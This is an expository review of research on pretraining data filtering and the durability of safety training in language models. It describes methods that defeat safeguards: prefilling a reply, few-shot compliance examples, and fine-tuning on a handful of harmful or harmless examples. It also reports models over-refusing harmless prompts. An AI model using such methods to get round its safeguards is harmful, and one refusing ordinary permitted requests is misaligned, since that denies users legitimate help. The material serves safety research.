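The researchers used two tests of the model's safety. In one, they wrote the beginning of the model's reply. If the reply already starts with "the", the model has to continue from there and can't open with an apology. They tried two beginnings and recorded the higher attack success rate. In the other test, they fine-tuned the model further on harmless material.

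| Training data | Attack success with the reply begun | Attack success after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful reverse facts removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful reverse facts rewritten with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Every unsafe effect removed | near zero | near zero |

A model that had never read a harmful reverse fact could still work one out and produce it fairly often, even though it had learned to refuse the question.

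Rewriting worked less well than deletion, which seems to contradict Maini and colleagues' finding that retold text made models safer. The results probably differ because the texts are harmful for different reasons. In MedSafetyWorld, the dangerous information is the link between a drug and its effect, so a warning not to cause heart failure with Peldrin still reveals that link. Many of the requests in Maini and colleagues' tests depend less on a single secret fact, so retold text can teach a model how to treat a subject without giving it the answer.

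Removing every mention of unsafe effects from the training data nearly eliminated successful attacks, because the model no longer had the facts to reason from. But accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%. Some of that loss may have occurred because questions about a drug's dangerous side effects count as safe, and this model had never read about such effects. A medical assistant trained this way couldn't warn a patient that two drugs are dangerous together.

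Li, Tang and colleagues did better by removing only the harmful reverse facts and inserting short safety judgments throughout the text. This lowered the two attack success rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, with 75.00% accuracy on safe questions.

Xu and colleagues warned in 2020 that a filtered model would learn too little about harmful text to respond to it well. In MedSafetyWorld the problem is almost the reverse, because the filtered model can infer harmful facts from the safe ones. If models become better at generalising from safe text, they should handle unfamiliar abuse more easily, but they should also infer dangerous answers more easily.

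Showing a model more harmful text may help it recognise abuse, but it also gives the model more facts to reason from. Stricter filtering removes those facts along with useful knowledge, as the loss of accuracy shows.

The percentages are weak evidence about commercial chatbots, because the models were tiny and the researchers built a world in which every fact works in both directions. Real harmful knowledge is often harder to infer. For example, someone who reads that a chemical explodes doesn't learn how to make it. But the experiment does show that a model can learn harmful answers from a corpus that passes a perfect filter, which counts against any claim that safe data guarantees a safe model.

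### Image generators trained without unsafe images

Researchers have varied the share of unsafe training data more carefully for image generators than for chatbots. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on different versions of a corpus of about eight million captioned images made by other image generators. A classifier flagged 1.2% of the images as unsafe, in categories such as violence, nudity and self-harm.

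The researchers removed all flagged images from one version of the corpus and duplicated them in others to raise their share. Each model then produced images for 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial prompts designed to elicit unsafe images.

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe output, safe prompts | Unsafe output, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% (original corpus) | 0.9% | 22.8% |
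| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

Filtering made no measurable difference with safe prompts, where hardly any output was unsafe anyway. All its benefit came with adversarial prompts. The mild version of the warning predicts the opposite, that filtering should help less when the user supplies the harmful text.

Filtering the original corpus reduced unsafe output from 22.8% to 18.3%, or by about a fifth. Friedrich and colleagues emphasise a larger fall of about a third, from 28.2% to 18.3%, but the corpus behind the 28.2% figure contained extra copies of unsafe images.

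That effect is modest but much better established than the five-point gap between Maini and colleagues' models. When Friedrich and colleagues repeated training from a different random start, the results for three of the versions changed by no more than 0.4 percentage points. A model three times as large gave similar results. Four safety classifiers gave different estimates of how much of the output was unsafe, but all of them rated the model trained without unsafe images as safer than the one trained on the original corpus.

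The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images in the training data, 20.6% of outputs across all prompts were unsafe when the corpus had eight million images, and 26.2% when it had one million. If language models behave similarly, adding a lot of safe text could partly substitute for removing harmful text, though the study did not test this on language models.

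More surprisingly, 16.6% of outputs across all prompts were still unsafe when the training data contained no flagged images. The classifier may have missed some unsafe images, so Friedrich and colleagues built a stricter corpus that excluded every image flagged by any of the four classifiers. The rate fell only to 13.6%. When they used real web images instead of synthetic ones, with the original filtering, the rate was 23.1%.

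Part of the explanation is that each generator used a text encoder, a separately trained language model that converts the prompt into numbers, and Friedrich and colleagues had not filtered the encoder's training data. Replacing it with an encoder trained to suppress unsafe meanings lowered the rate from 16.6% to 9.6%. But removing the direction that seemed to represent unsafe content in the original encoder's output didn't help, so the researchers doubt that the encoder accounts for everything.

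They suspect that the generator also composes unsafe scenes from safe parts, much as a model in MedSafetyWorld combines safe facts. A generator that has learned to draw a knife, a frightened person and a red stain can combine all three in one picture. The results for different kinds of harm are consistent with this. Nudity and sexual content increased strongly with the share of unsafe training images, while hate and self-harm showed no clear trend. A generator presumably needs naked bodies in its training images to draw one well, but a humiliating scene can consist entirely of ordinary people and objects.

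Like the chatbots, the image generators became less safe after harmless fine-tuning. Friedrich and colleagues trained them further on a small collection of attractive pictures that all four classifiers labeled safe. Unsafe output from the model trained without unsafe images rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, the largest increase among the models trained on about eight million images. The image generators may have become less safe because the fine-tuning made them all better at drawing, including drawing what the adversarial prompts described.

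Even so, the model that had seen no flagged images remained the safest. Its lead over the model with the most unsafe data shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9, whereas Maini and colleagues' safe-only chatbot ended up behind the unfiltered one. The image generators had no refusal training and drew whatever they could, so seeing fewer unsafe images could only make them safer. A chatbot also has to recognise and decline harmful requests, and filtering might make refusal harder to teach or easier to lose.

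## How well does fine-tuning hold back what broad pretraining has taught?

The standard pipeline leaves harmful text in the pretraining data and relies on fine-tuning to stop the model from using it. In Maini and colleagues' experiment, safety training made the unfiltered model refuse almost every harmful request, but further training on a little school mathematics brought most of the unsafe replies back. Other researchers have found similar results. A small amount of safety training can greatly change a model's behaviour while changing little inside the model, so later training easily undoes it.

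### A few hundred safety examples

In 2023, many open chatbots had learned to follow instructions from general-purpose data that contained little about safety. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 20,000 instructions of this kind. They read its replies to 50 malicious instructions and judged 44 unsafe.

They then repeated the fine-tuning with between 100 and 2,000 safety examples mixed in. Each example paired a harmful request, such as one for a guide to breaking into a house, with a safe reply, usually a refusal. The model's replies started to become less harmful with only 100 safety examples, and were much less harmful with 500 to 1,000, which is between 2% and 5% of the fine-tuning data. A larger LLaMA model and Falcon, a model from another family, showed similar patterns.

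The safety examples barely reduced the model's general ability. Its accuracy on a test of yes-or-no reading questions was 77.2% with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

So few examples may have been enough because the model could already give decent answers. Even without safety examples, it usually answered well when researchers asked for its opinion, for instance on whether violence against women is a migrants' issue. It was much more likely to go along with such a claim when told to write a reason for it. The safety examples perhaps only had to teach it when to object, not how. This fits the Llama 2 developers' view that a broadly trained model needs fewer examples in safety tuning. But Bianchi and colleagues did not fine-tune a model trained on filtered data for comparison, and LLaMA may have picked up its decent opinions from the general instructions, which a commercial model had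 helped to write.

The safety training did not transfer well between phrasings. When the test consisted of instructions, training on harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") worked less well than training on harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide"). With 2,000 safety examples, the model was also too cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a question about killing weeds. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few harmless prompts of this sort. They tested only direct requests, with no attempt to trick the model.

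### Why clean examples are not enough

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, studied which data works best for safety training. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) to further train four open chatbots from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each training example contained a harmful request, a safe reply to prefer and an unsafe reply that the chatbot itself had given. Many requests were worded to get past a chatbot's refusals.

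This training reduced attack success rates by 10 to 30 percentage points, even on topics and attack styles left out of the training data. In three of the four chatbots, most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 examples.

The researchers then replaced a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the harmful requests with general preference data, which compares better and worse replies to ordinary requests. The more general data they used, the less safe the chatbots became. Chatbots trained on any mixture containing general data were less safe than those trained only on harmful requests, even when the number of harmful requests was the same. The general data therefore seems to have weakened the safety training beyond the effect of having fewer harmful requests.

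Both studies suggest that fine-tuning makes a model safer by showing it harmful requests with good replies. Data with everything harmful removed lacks these examples. Such data can make ordinary conversation milder, as it did for Lu and colleagues' chatbots, but training on polite conversations did not help BlenderBot withstand provocation. A developer who cleans the fine-tuning data thoroughly may therefore remove the examples the model most needs.

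The right amount of safety data depends on the model. After training on nearly 4,000 examples, the largest Llama chatbot refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. The largest Qwen chatbot's refusal rate stayed stable even with 100,000 examples. The Llama chatbots also became safe with much less training than the Qwen ones, and a model's family mattered more than its size. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues suspect that pretraining choices caused the difference, but they found nothing in the developers' published reports that could explain it.

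### What preference training changes inside a model

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined what happens to a model's toxic tendencies when preference training suppresses them. They used GPT-2 medium, a small model, because they could trace where its insults came from.

Besides attention heads, each layer of a transformer has a block that adds information to the model's activations. In GPT-2 medium, each block contains 4,096 pairs of vectors. The first vector in a pair, the key k, responds to a pattern in the activations x. The second, the value v, makes certain words more or less likely:

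output = Σᵢ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

The function σ is close to zero unless the activations match a value's key, so the value has little effect otherwise. Lee and colleagues found values that promote toxic words, including one that makes "idiots", "stupid" and "smug" more likely.

They then trained the model with DPO to prefer harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences over toxic ones. On 1,199 prompts known to draw extremely toxic text, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Given "You are such a piece of", the original model continued with an obscenity, while the trained model wrote "work" and went on to praise the person.

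DPO left the toxic values almost unchanged. It made tiny adjustments throughout the network, which together moved the activations away from the patterns that trigger the toxic keys. To confirm this, Lee and colleagues made seven of those keys easier to trigger. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

This evidence led Li, Chen and colleagues to try adding 4chan posts to the pretraining data. It can equally support filtering, since a model that never learned to produce insults has nothing for later training to reactivate. But it comes from one small model and one training method, DPO, which discourages a model from moving far from its starting point. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is why the changes were so small and widely spread. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning usually has no such constraint and might alter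 a model differently.

### The first words of a reply

Safety training also affects some parts of a reply more than others. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) sent 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained Llama 2 model. Of its replies, 96.1% began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

The researchers then gave base models the first words of a refusal and had them finish the reply. The table shows how often the result was harmful.

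| Opening words supplied | Llama 2 7B, base model | Gemma 7B, base model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Starting their replies with five words of refusal made the base models almost as safe as their safety-trained versions. The base models had learned from ordinary text in pretraining that people who begin by declining to do something seldom go on to do it. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by making a refusal's opening words more likely.

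To see whether this is what happens, Qi, Panda and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base models one token at a time. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ_w p(w) · log(p(w) / q(w))

The divergence between a safety-trained model's next-token probabilities and its base model's is zero when the two models make identical predictions. On harmful replies, it was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. A safety-trained model that has begun a harmful reply will therefore continue it much as the base model would. When researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful reply, the share of harmful results rose from near zero to over 50% as they made that beginning longer.

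Much of this comes from the usual training data. People who write example replies do not normally write ones that start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. Preference training has the same gap, because it scores replies that the model wrote itself. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, hardly any harmful replies remain to penalise.

The model may still recognise the harm while it writes. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signals of harmfulness became clearer the further it got into a harmful reply. These signals were strong only when researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the chatbot's turn, and were much weaker at the words the model was writing. Recognising harm evidently does little good unless the model's training connects that recognition to stopping.

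Developers can make safety training affect later parts of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained a model on replies that start out harmful and then turn into refusals, which made it more robust to several kinds of attack. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes preference training in stages, which suppressed unsafe replies about three times as strongly as standard DPO across three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of ordinary safety training has usually faded, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. So shallow safety results largely from how developers have trained models, and better fine-tuning can reduce it.

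### Why harmless training weakens refusals

Developers often fine-tune a finished chatbot again to suit it to a particular job. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can weaken the chatbot's refusals even when the new data is harmless. Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo both became more likely to comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning on common collections of ordinary instructions. Explicitly harmful examples weakened refusals more, and ten were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. But harmless data may be the bigger worry for a well-meaning developer, because a company that fine-tunes a chatbot to tutor schoolchildren, for example, has no reason to expect that its lessons will make the chatbot less safe.

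Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that learning to be more helpful conflicts with learning to refuse. The later work on opening words points to a more specific explanation. Replies in ordinary instruction data nearly always begin by answering, so training on them should make models less likely to open with a refusal, and the opening is where safety training has its main effect. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning also changes the first few tokens most. Six small updates to Llama-2-7B-Chat raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%.

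Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, proposed a more general theory, which they call elasticity. Suppose a model has learned a huge pretraining dataset D₁ and a much smaller safety dataset D₂, and then trains on a little new data. Its fit to both older datasets gets worse. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the amounts by which the fit worsens, the theory predicts that, roughly,

|D₁| · Δ₁ = |D₂| · Δ₂

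where |D| is the size of a dataset. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. If the pretraining data contained a trillion tokens and the safety data ten million, the model's fit to the safety data would worsen 100,000 times as much. That figure should not be taken literally, because the proof treats the model as if it had learned all the data together, whereas developers train in stages.

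Their experiments support the general idea. They fine-tuned two models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but they lost that safety faster and ended up less safe than models trained on fewer. Safety also initially fell faster in larger models and in models pretrained on more text.

But the later examples were unsafe, so the models may have been learning from them rather than returning to what pretraining had taught them. Mathematics is a better test because it contains nothing unsafe to learn, and Maini and colleagues' unfiltered model still went most of the way back to its pretrained behavior after training on it.

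Ji and colleagues briefly suggest that if models drift back towards what they learned in pretraining, cleaner pretraining data should help, although they consider it expensive. However, Maini and colleagues' safe-only model ended up complying with slightly more harmful requests than the unfiltered one. Perhaps models return to a base model's tendency to continue whatever text it receives, rather than to toxic text in particular. Deleting harmful documents does not teach a model to refuse, so a safe-only model that loses the refusals it learned in fine-tuning has no others.

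More recent tests by Li, Tang and colleagues show that this weakness extends beyond the standard pipeline. They pretrained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on educational web pages and gave it ordinary safety fine-tuning. It complied with almost no direct harmful requests, but after fine-tuning on harmful examples it complied with more than 75%. A publicly released model from Maini and colleagues, pretrained with a combination of filtering and safe rewriting, also complied with more than 75% after fine-tuning on harmful examples.

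Li, Tang and colleagues also taught models to label text as safe or unsafe while writing. When models had learned this only in post-training, harmful fine-tuning quickly erased it. It lasted longer in models that had also learned it during pretraining.

### Traces of earlier harmful training

If fine-tuning mostly hides what a model learned before, two models that refuse equally well could still differ internally. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, tested this with pairs of models from the Qwen1.5 family. They gave one model in each pair safety training on 1,000 harmful requests with safe replies. They trained the other to comply with those requests before giving it the same safety training.

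Both models in each pair then refused nearly everything. Yang and colleagues next fine-tuned them on increasing numbers of harmful examples and measured how often the models complied with 320 harmful requests, averaging the results over three training runs.

| Model | Earlier harmful training | Attack success at the start | After 200 harmful examples | After 400 | After 800 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
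| 0.5 billion parameters | No | 0.2% | 18.5% | 27.0% | 22.9% | 26.7% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Yes | 0.4% | 25.4% | 31.6% | 30.1% | 29.6% |
| 4 billion parameters | No | 0.2% | 32.9% | 36.1% | 43.6% | 40.7% |
| 4 billion parameters | Yes | 0.0% | 44.8% | 45.9% | 43.4% | 41.0% |
| 7 billion parameters | No | 0.1% | 43.3% | 43.6% | 49.5% | 45.8% |
| 7 billion parameters | Yes | 0.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% | 54.4% | 51.5% |

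After 200 examples, earlier harmful training had raised the attack success rate by about 7 points for the smallest model and about 12 points for the middle one. Those gaps are roughly five and seven standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, even with only three runs. The middle model's gap had disappeared by 800 examples, which suggests that the earlier training affected how quickly the model became unsafe more than how unsafe it could become.

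For the largest model, the gap after 200 examples was 4 points, well within the variation between runs. It stayed between 3 and 6 points after that, so there may be a small real effect, but there was no sign in this experiment that it grows with model size. Size mattered more for the models without earlier harmful training. After the same 200 examples, attacks succeeded 18.5% of the time on the smallest of these models and 43.3% on the largest, in line with Ji and colleagues' finding that larger models lose their safety training faster.

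Yang and colleagues also looked for differences before the harmful fine-tuning began. They translated the models' activations into lists of the 20 words most strongly associated with each, then counted the words for harmful goals or methods. In one case, "phishing" appeared in a list while the model was refusing a request, although neither the request nor the refusal contained the word. The models with earlier harmful training had more such words on average, but the difference was only about a tenth of a word per list in the middle-sized model, and for some kinds of harm they had fewer.

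The experiment is weaker evidence about pretraining than it might seem. All the models had the same broad pretraining, and the "exposure" was training to comply with harmful requests, which is very different from training on web pages that contain abuse. The harmful examples at the end came from the same set of 1,000, so the exposed models were relearning answers they had already been trained on. No model was given 1,000 harmless examples at the start, so the extra training itself could explain some of the difference.

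The harmful scenarios in Lu, Tang and Cavallaro's experiment had the opposite effect, perhaps because they came with critiques of the unsafe replies, whereas Yang and colleagues' models had simply learned to give such replies.

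## What happens when dangerous knowledge is removed and the user supplies it?

Fine-tuning can teach a model to refuse a dangerous question without removing the answer from the model, so later training can bring the answer back. Developers therefore have a reason to filter out text about weapons, even if filtering out insults does little good, because later training can't bring back an answer the model never learned. But a user can still supply the missing facts, for instance by pasting in a scientific paper. The filtered model is then in much the same position as the chatbot in the 2020 warning.

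### Knowledge and behaviour

Some harmful replies, such as working instructions for a weapon, depend on exact technical facts. A model that lacks those facts can't produce the instructions, even if it tends to comply with such requests. Insults, by contrast, require only common words and a tendency to use them.

*Deep Ignorance* explains why filtering seems to work well in some experiments and badly in others by distinguishing precise scientific knowledge from propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, so a filter that finds those documents can prevent a model from learning it. Propensities don't require precise information. A model could learn rudeness from a quarrel in a novel and compliance from any collection of helpful replies, and such text remains in the training data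 after the worst documents are deleted.

Ignorance doesn't make a model cautious, though. When Rathi and Radford asked their medically ignorant models about health, some answers were fluent but completely false, such as a warning that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer. A model like this may still answer someone who wants to do harm, although its answers are of little use to them. False answers to ordinary medical questions are dangerous in themselves.

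### Removing text about biological threats

*Deep Ignorance*, a paper from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and instructions. The filtered and unfiltered models had the same design and trained on the same amount of text.

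The filter first checked documents against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers that experts considered relevant to biological threats. It flagged any document containing at least two of the terms. The researchers either deleted all flagged documents, about 8% of the web text, or sent them to a classifier that could keep the harmless ones. In a test, the list flagged 98% of the threat-related documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

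To measure what the models knew, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-choice biology questions that experts chose as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Random guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer choices alone. They also ran a second version of the test, in which the model never saw the four answers together. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately and counted the most probable as its choice.

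| Filter | Threat-related questions, choices shown | Threat-related questions, choices hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with the classifier added for the final 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer choices were hidden, but still scored 9 or 10 points above chance when the choices were shown, perhaps because knowledge of general biology and clues in the wording helped them rule out wrong answers. Filtering hardly lowered their general ability, measured as an average over four common tests. Two of the models appeared to improve, but mainly because of their scores on a test of predicting a passage's last word, so this is weak evidence that filtering makes models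 more capable.

The filter might also have removed exam-style text and left the filtered models bad at multiple-choice questions. To check this, the researchers trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on almost 100,000 more texts with multiple-choice questions, after removing any that contained the listed terms. Both models improved by about two points on the threat-related questions and the gap between them remained, so the filtered model evidently lacked the facts rather than practice with the format.

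### A smaller effect at Anthropic

The AI company Anthropic reported a similar experiment in the same month, August 2025. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then training pairs of models from scratch, with one model in each pair trained on the filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions from the WMDP collection from 33.7% to 30.8%.

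They describe this as a 33% reduction because they measure accuracy relative to guessing. If a is a model's accuracy, the share of above-chance performance that survives filtering is

(a_filtered − 25%) / (a_unfiltered − 25%) = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67

So filtering removed about a third of a rather small amount of knowledge. By the same formula, the *Deep Ignorance* model with the classifier added in the final stage kept 50% of the unfiltered model's above-chance performance with the answer choices and 16% without them. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different questions, models and filters.

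Chen and colleagues reported a margin of 0.4 points for both accuracies, so the drop of 2.9 points is probably real. But they chose the filter and its threshold using results on these questions, so the drop may be smaller on new ones. They found no significant loss on tests of prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or ordinary science at the chosen threshold.

Of the classifiers Chen and colleagues tested, a large model prompted with a description of harmful content was the best at sorting sample documents written by a language model. But when they used it to recheck documents flagged by a classifier that needed less compute, filtering slightly increased the trained model's score on the dangerous questions. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the samples. It is therefore hard to judge a filter before training a model on the filtered data.

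### Training the knowledge back in

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, so *Deep Ignorance* tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning its models on 24,453 papers about threat-related biology, the same collection the test questions came from. The training lasted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models learned some of the material but still scored well below the unfiltered model.

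Circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's activations when it processes a chosen subject, protected unfiltered models about as well as filtering did before any further training. A small amount of training on the papers undid this protection. So did training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats, which didn't change the filtered models' scores at all.

By contrast, Maini and colleagues' unfiltered chatbot refused far fewer harmful requests after a little training on school mathematics. The two results fit the distinction between knowledge and behaviour. Training on mathematics can easily change how a model tends to open a reply, but neither the mathematics nor Wikipedia articles on other subjects contain the deleted facts.

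Rathi and Radford also found that filtering was harder to undo than post-training. They compared their filtered models with one that had learned medicine and was then trained to disrupt its representation of the subject. For their largest models, restoring normal performance on medical text took 13 times as many tokens after filtering out individual medical words, but only 1.5 times as many after removing whole documents.

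The protection is still limited. The 305 million tokens are less than a thousandth of what the models read in pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* notes that this is not much data, and that someone able to run 100 steps of training could easily run thousands. According to the paper, suitable data will probably be harder to obtain than computing power, since the WMDP collection and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Nobody has measured how good an attacker's data would need to be.

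They also tried to strengthen the filter by training the models on versions of the papers that a language model had rewritten to contain false information. This gave no convincing extra protection and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect the false papers made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

### Putting the missing text in the prompt

The closest parallel to the 2020 warning is a test of what the filtered models do when given the missing information. *Deep Ignorance* used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to write a four-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from papers on threat-related biology. Every model answered the questions in two forms. In the closed-book form, it saw only the question and had to rely on what it had learned. In the open-book form, it also saw the abstract.

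Filtering removed the model's dangerous knowledge but not its ability to use that knowledge when the prompt supplied it. On the closed-book version of the test, the filtered model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. In a summary of the results, *Deep Ignorance* reports that the filtered model scored almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the abstract.

Suppose a user supplies a passage stating that velline, an invented alloy, softens at 412 degrees, then asks at what temperature velline softens. A model whose training data never mentioned velline can find the answer by matching the name in the question to the name in the passage. It learned to do that from recipes, news reports and the rest of its training data, so a filter would have to remove far more than dangerous text to prevent it.

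This result supports the mild version of the warning, that filtering helps less when the user supplies the harmful text. Experiments on toxicity gave that version little support, because filtering reduced toxic output about as much for toxic prompts as for others. The results may differ because the tasks differ. To continue a toxic sentence, a model has to choose words from its whole vocabulary, and filtering makes toxic words less likely. In the open-book test, all four answers are already in the prompt, and the model only has to pick the one that fits the abstract.

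These results do not support the strong claim that filtering makes a model worse at handling harmful input. Even with the abstract, the filtered model was slightly less accurate than the unfiltered one, which in this test means slightly safer. It also understood most of the unfamiliar material the user gave it, although the original worry was that an under-exposed model would understand too little.

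It is less certain how much understanding the questions required. According to the study, a non-expert could easily answer them with the abstract in hand. But Claude was told to write challenging questions that also needed solid background knowledge. If many of the questions were like that, the filtered model did more than look up answers. If most were simple, the test gives little evidence of whether the model could apply a new method or notice a mistake in one.

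The models in this test were also not chatbots and had not been trained to refuse, so the results can't show whether a filtered chatbot would decline to work with a dangerous document. Circuit breaking is one way to add such a barrier. Filtered models with circuit breaking couldn't answer the questions properly even with the abstract in the prompt. But when the researchers first fine-tuned the models on threat-related papers and then supplied the abstract, no combination of defences was effective.

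### Supplying examples instead of facts

A user can also fill the prompt with examples of how to respond. In one attack on its own models, *Deep Ignorance* put 16 other threat-related questions with correct answers before the real one. The filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered model. The examples showed what an answer should look like but didn't contain the fact the model needed.

The same kind of attack had a very different effect on behaviour. The researchers tested two of Maini and colleagues' chatbots, one trained on unfiltered data and one on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They showed each chatbot examples of harmful requests with compliant replies, followed by a new harmful request. On average, across versions with and without extra defences, the filtered chatbot was much more vulnerable than the unfiltered one.

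That is some of the most direct evidence for the strong version of the warning, because the user supplies harmful text and the filtered model does worse. But the evidence is limited. There was only one chatbot of each kind, each had only 1.7 billion parameters, and the researchers caution against extending the result to large models. The filtered chatbot failed by following the examples and complying. The test didn't measure whether it would repeat or agree with a user's insult.

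Filtering did little against fine-tuning here either. After training on 3,900 examples of harmful compliance, the filtered chatbot was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. *Deep Ignorance* presents both results as evidence that filtering is a more durable safeguard against dangerous knowledge than against harmful behaviour.

### Can a model refuse questions about a subject it never studied?

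A filtered model would be hard to control if it had to understand a dangerous subject before it could learn to decline questions about it. Rathi and Radford's medical models are the best test of this so far, because the filtered and unfiltered models received exactly the same refusal training.

Removing whole documents discarded a lot of harmless text, since only about half the words in the flagged documents were medical. Replacing single words could keep an article on indoor farming in the data while removing its passing mention of food poisoning. Rathi and Radford tried a third method that left medical words visible to the model but didn't train it to predict them.

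Replacing individual words removed far more knowledge than deleting documents. Training an unfiltered model to predict medical text as well as the largest word-filtered model would have taken about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for the largest document-filtered model. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models, up to 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size Rathi and Radford trained.

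After refusal training, the model that had never seen medical words refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model. The model that had seen the words without learning to predict them refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The increase in refusals therefore seems to depend on the words being new to the model, which fits Rathi and Radford's explanation that the model refuses whatever looks unfamiliar.

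Across three training runs, a model didn't need medical knowledge to decline medical questions, but it did need some exposure to the subject, because the refusal training included health questions paired with refusals. This training resembles the remedy Xu and colleagues proposed for chatbots in 2020, and here it worked on a model whose pretraining had left out medicine.

If the filtered model refused twice as often as the unfiltered one, the unfiltered model refused at most half of the health questions, even though it had just been trained to refuse such questions. It may have had too little fine-tuning, and more might have closed the gap.

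Refusing everything unfamiliar also means refusing harmless requests. Because the filtered models struggled to tell one branch of medicine from another, a developer couldn't easily train them to discuss one and decline the other. The same problem would arise with a model that should help with vaccines but not with weapons.

Rathi and Radford also did not combine refusal training with an open-book test. A model that has learned to decline questions full of unfamiliar words might also decline when a user pastes in a dangerous paper, or the paper might make the words familiar enough for the model to answer. Their results don't show which is more likely, and a developer who relies on filtering would need to know.

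### Search tools and uploaded documents

Missing knowledge can return without anyone trying to attack the model. Many chatbots search the web or read files that users upload, and that text enters the context just as a typed message does. A student who asks for a summary of a virology paper gives the model facts that a filter may have removed from its training data. This is usually harmless and useful, and a filtered model that couldn't read the paper would be a worse assistant.

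The open-book test simulates a perfect search, since the prompt always contains the right passage and nothing misleading. Real searches return irrelevant or contradictory pages, and a model with little background knowledge may be worse at choosing between them. Filtering might therefore protect more in practice than the test suggests, although *Deep Ignorance* did not test this with a real search tool.

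The *Deep Ignorance* researchers originally played down the danger for another reason. They argued that a model adds little by finding information that a person could find with a search engine. O'Brien (2026), who led the training of the models, has since withdrawn that argument. He writes that it reflected the chatbots of mid-2025, and that he now gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run his experiments, even though he can write the code himself. By the same reasoning, someone who already has a dangerous document could still benefit from a model that can do long, difficult work with it. Multiple-choice questions about a single abstract can't measure that kind of help.

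More capable models may also need less text to recover what a filter removed. Rathi and Radford suggest that such models might learn a subject from a few examples found through search. A model can sometimes infer a harmful answer from safe facts alone. Rathi and Radford think filtering would still be useful, because a model without the knowledge would have to reason at length about the subject, which a classifier could detect more easily than a short answer. This works only if the model writes out its reasoning and the developer can check it.

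A company that runs its own chatbot can control its search tool. *Deep Ignorance* suggests keeping sensitive scientific material out of the model and storing it in a separate database that only trusted users can search. The model could then give a vaccine researcher informed answers without making the same material available to anonymous users. Users could still upload such material themselves, so the company would also have to check what they provide.

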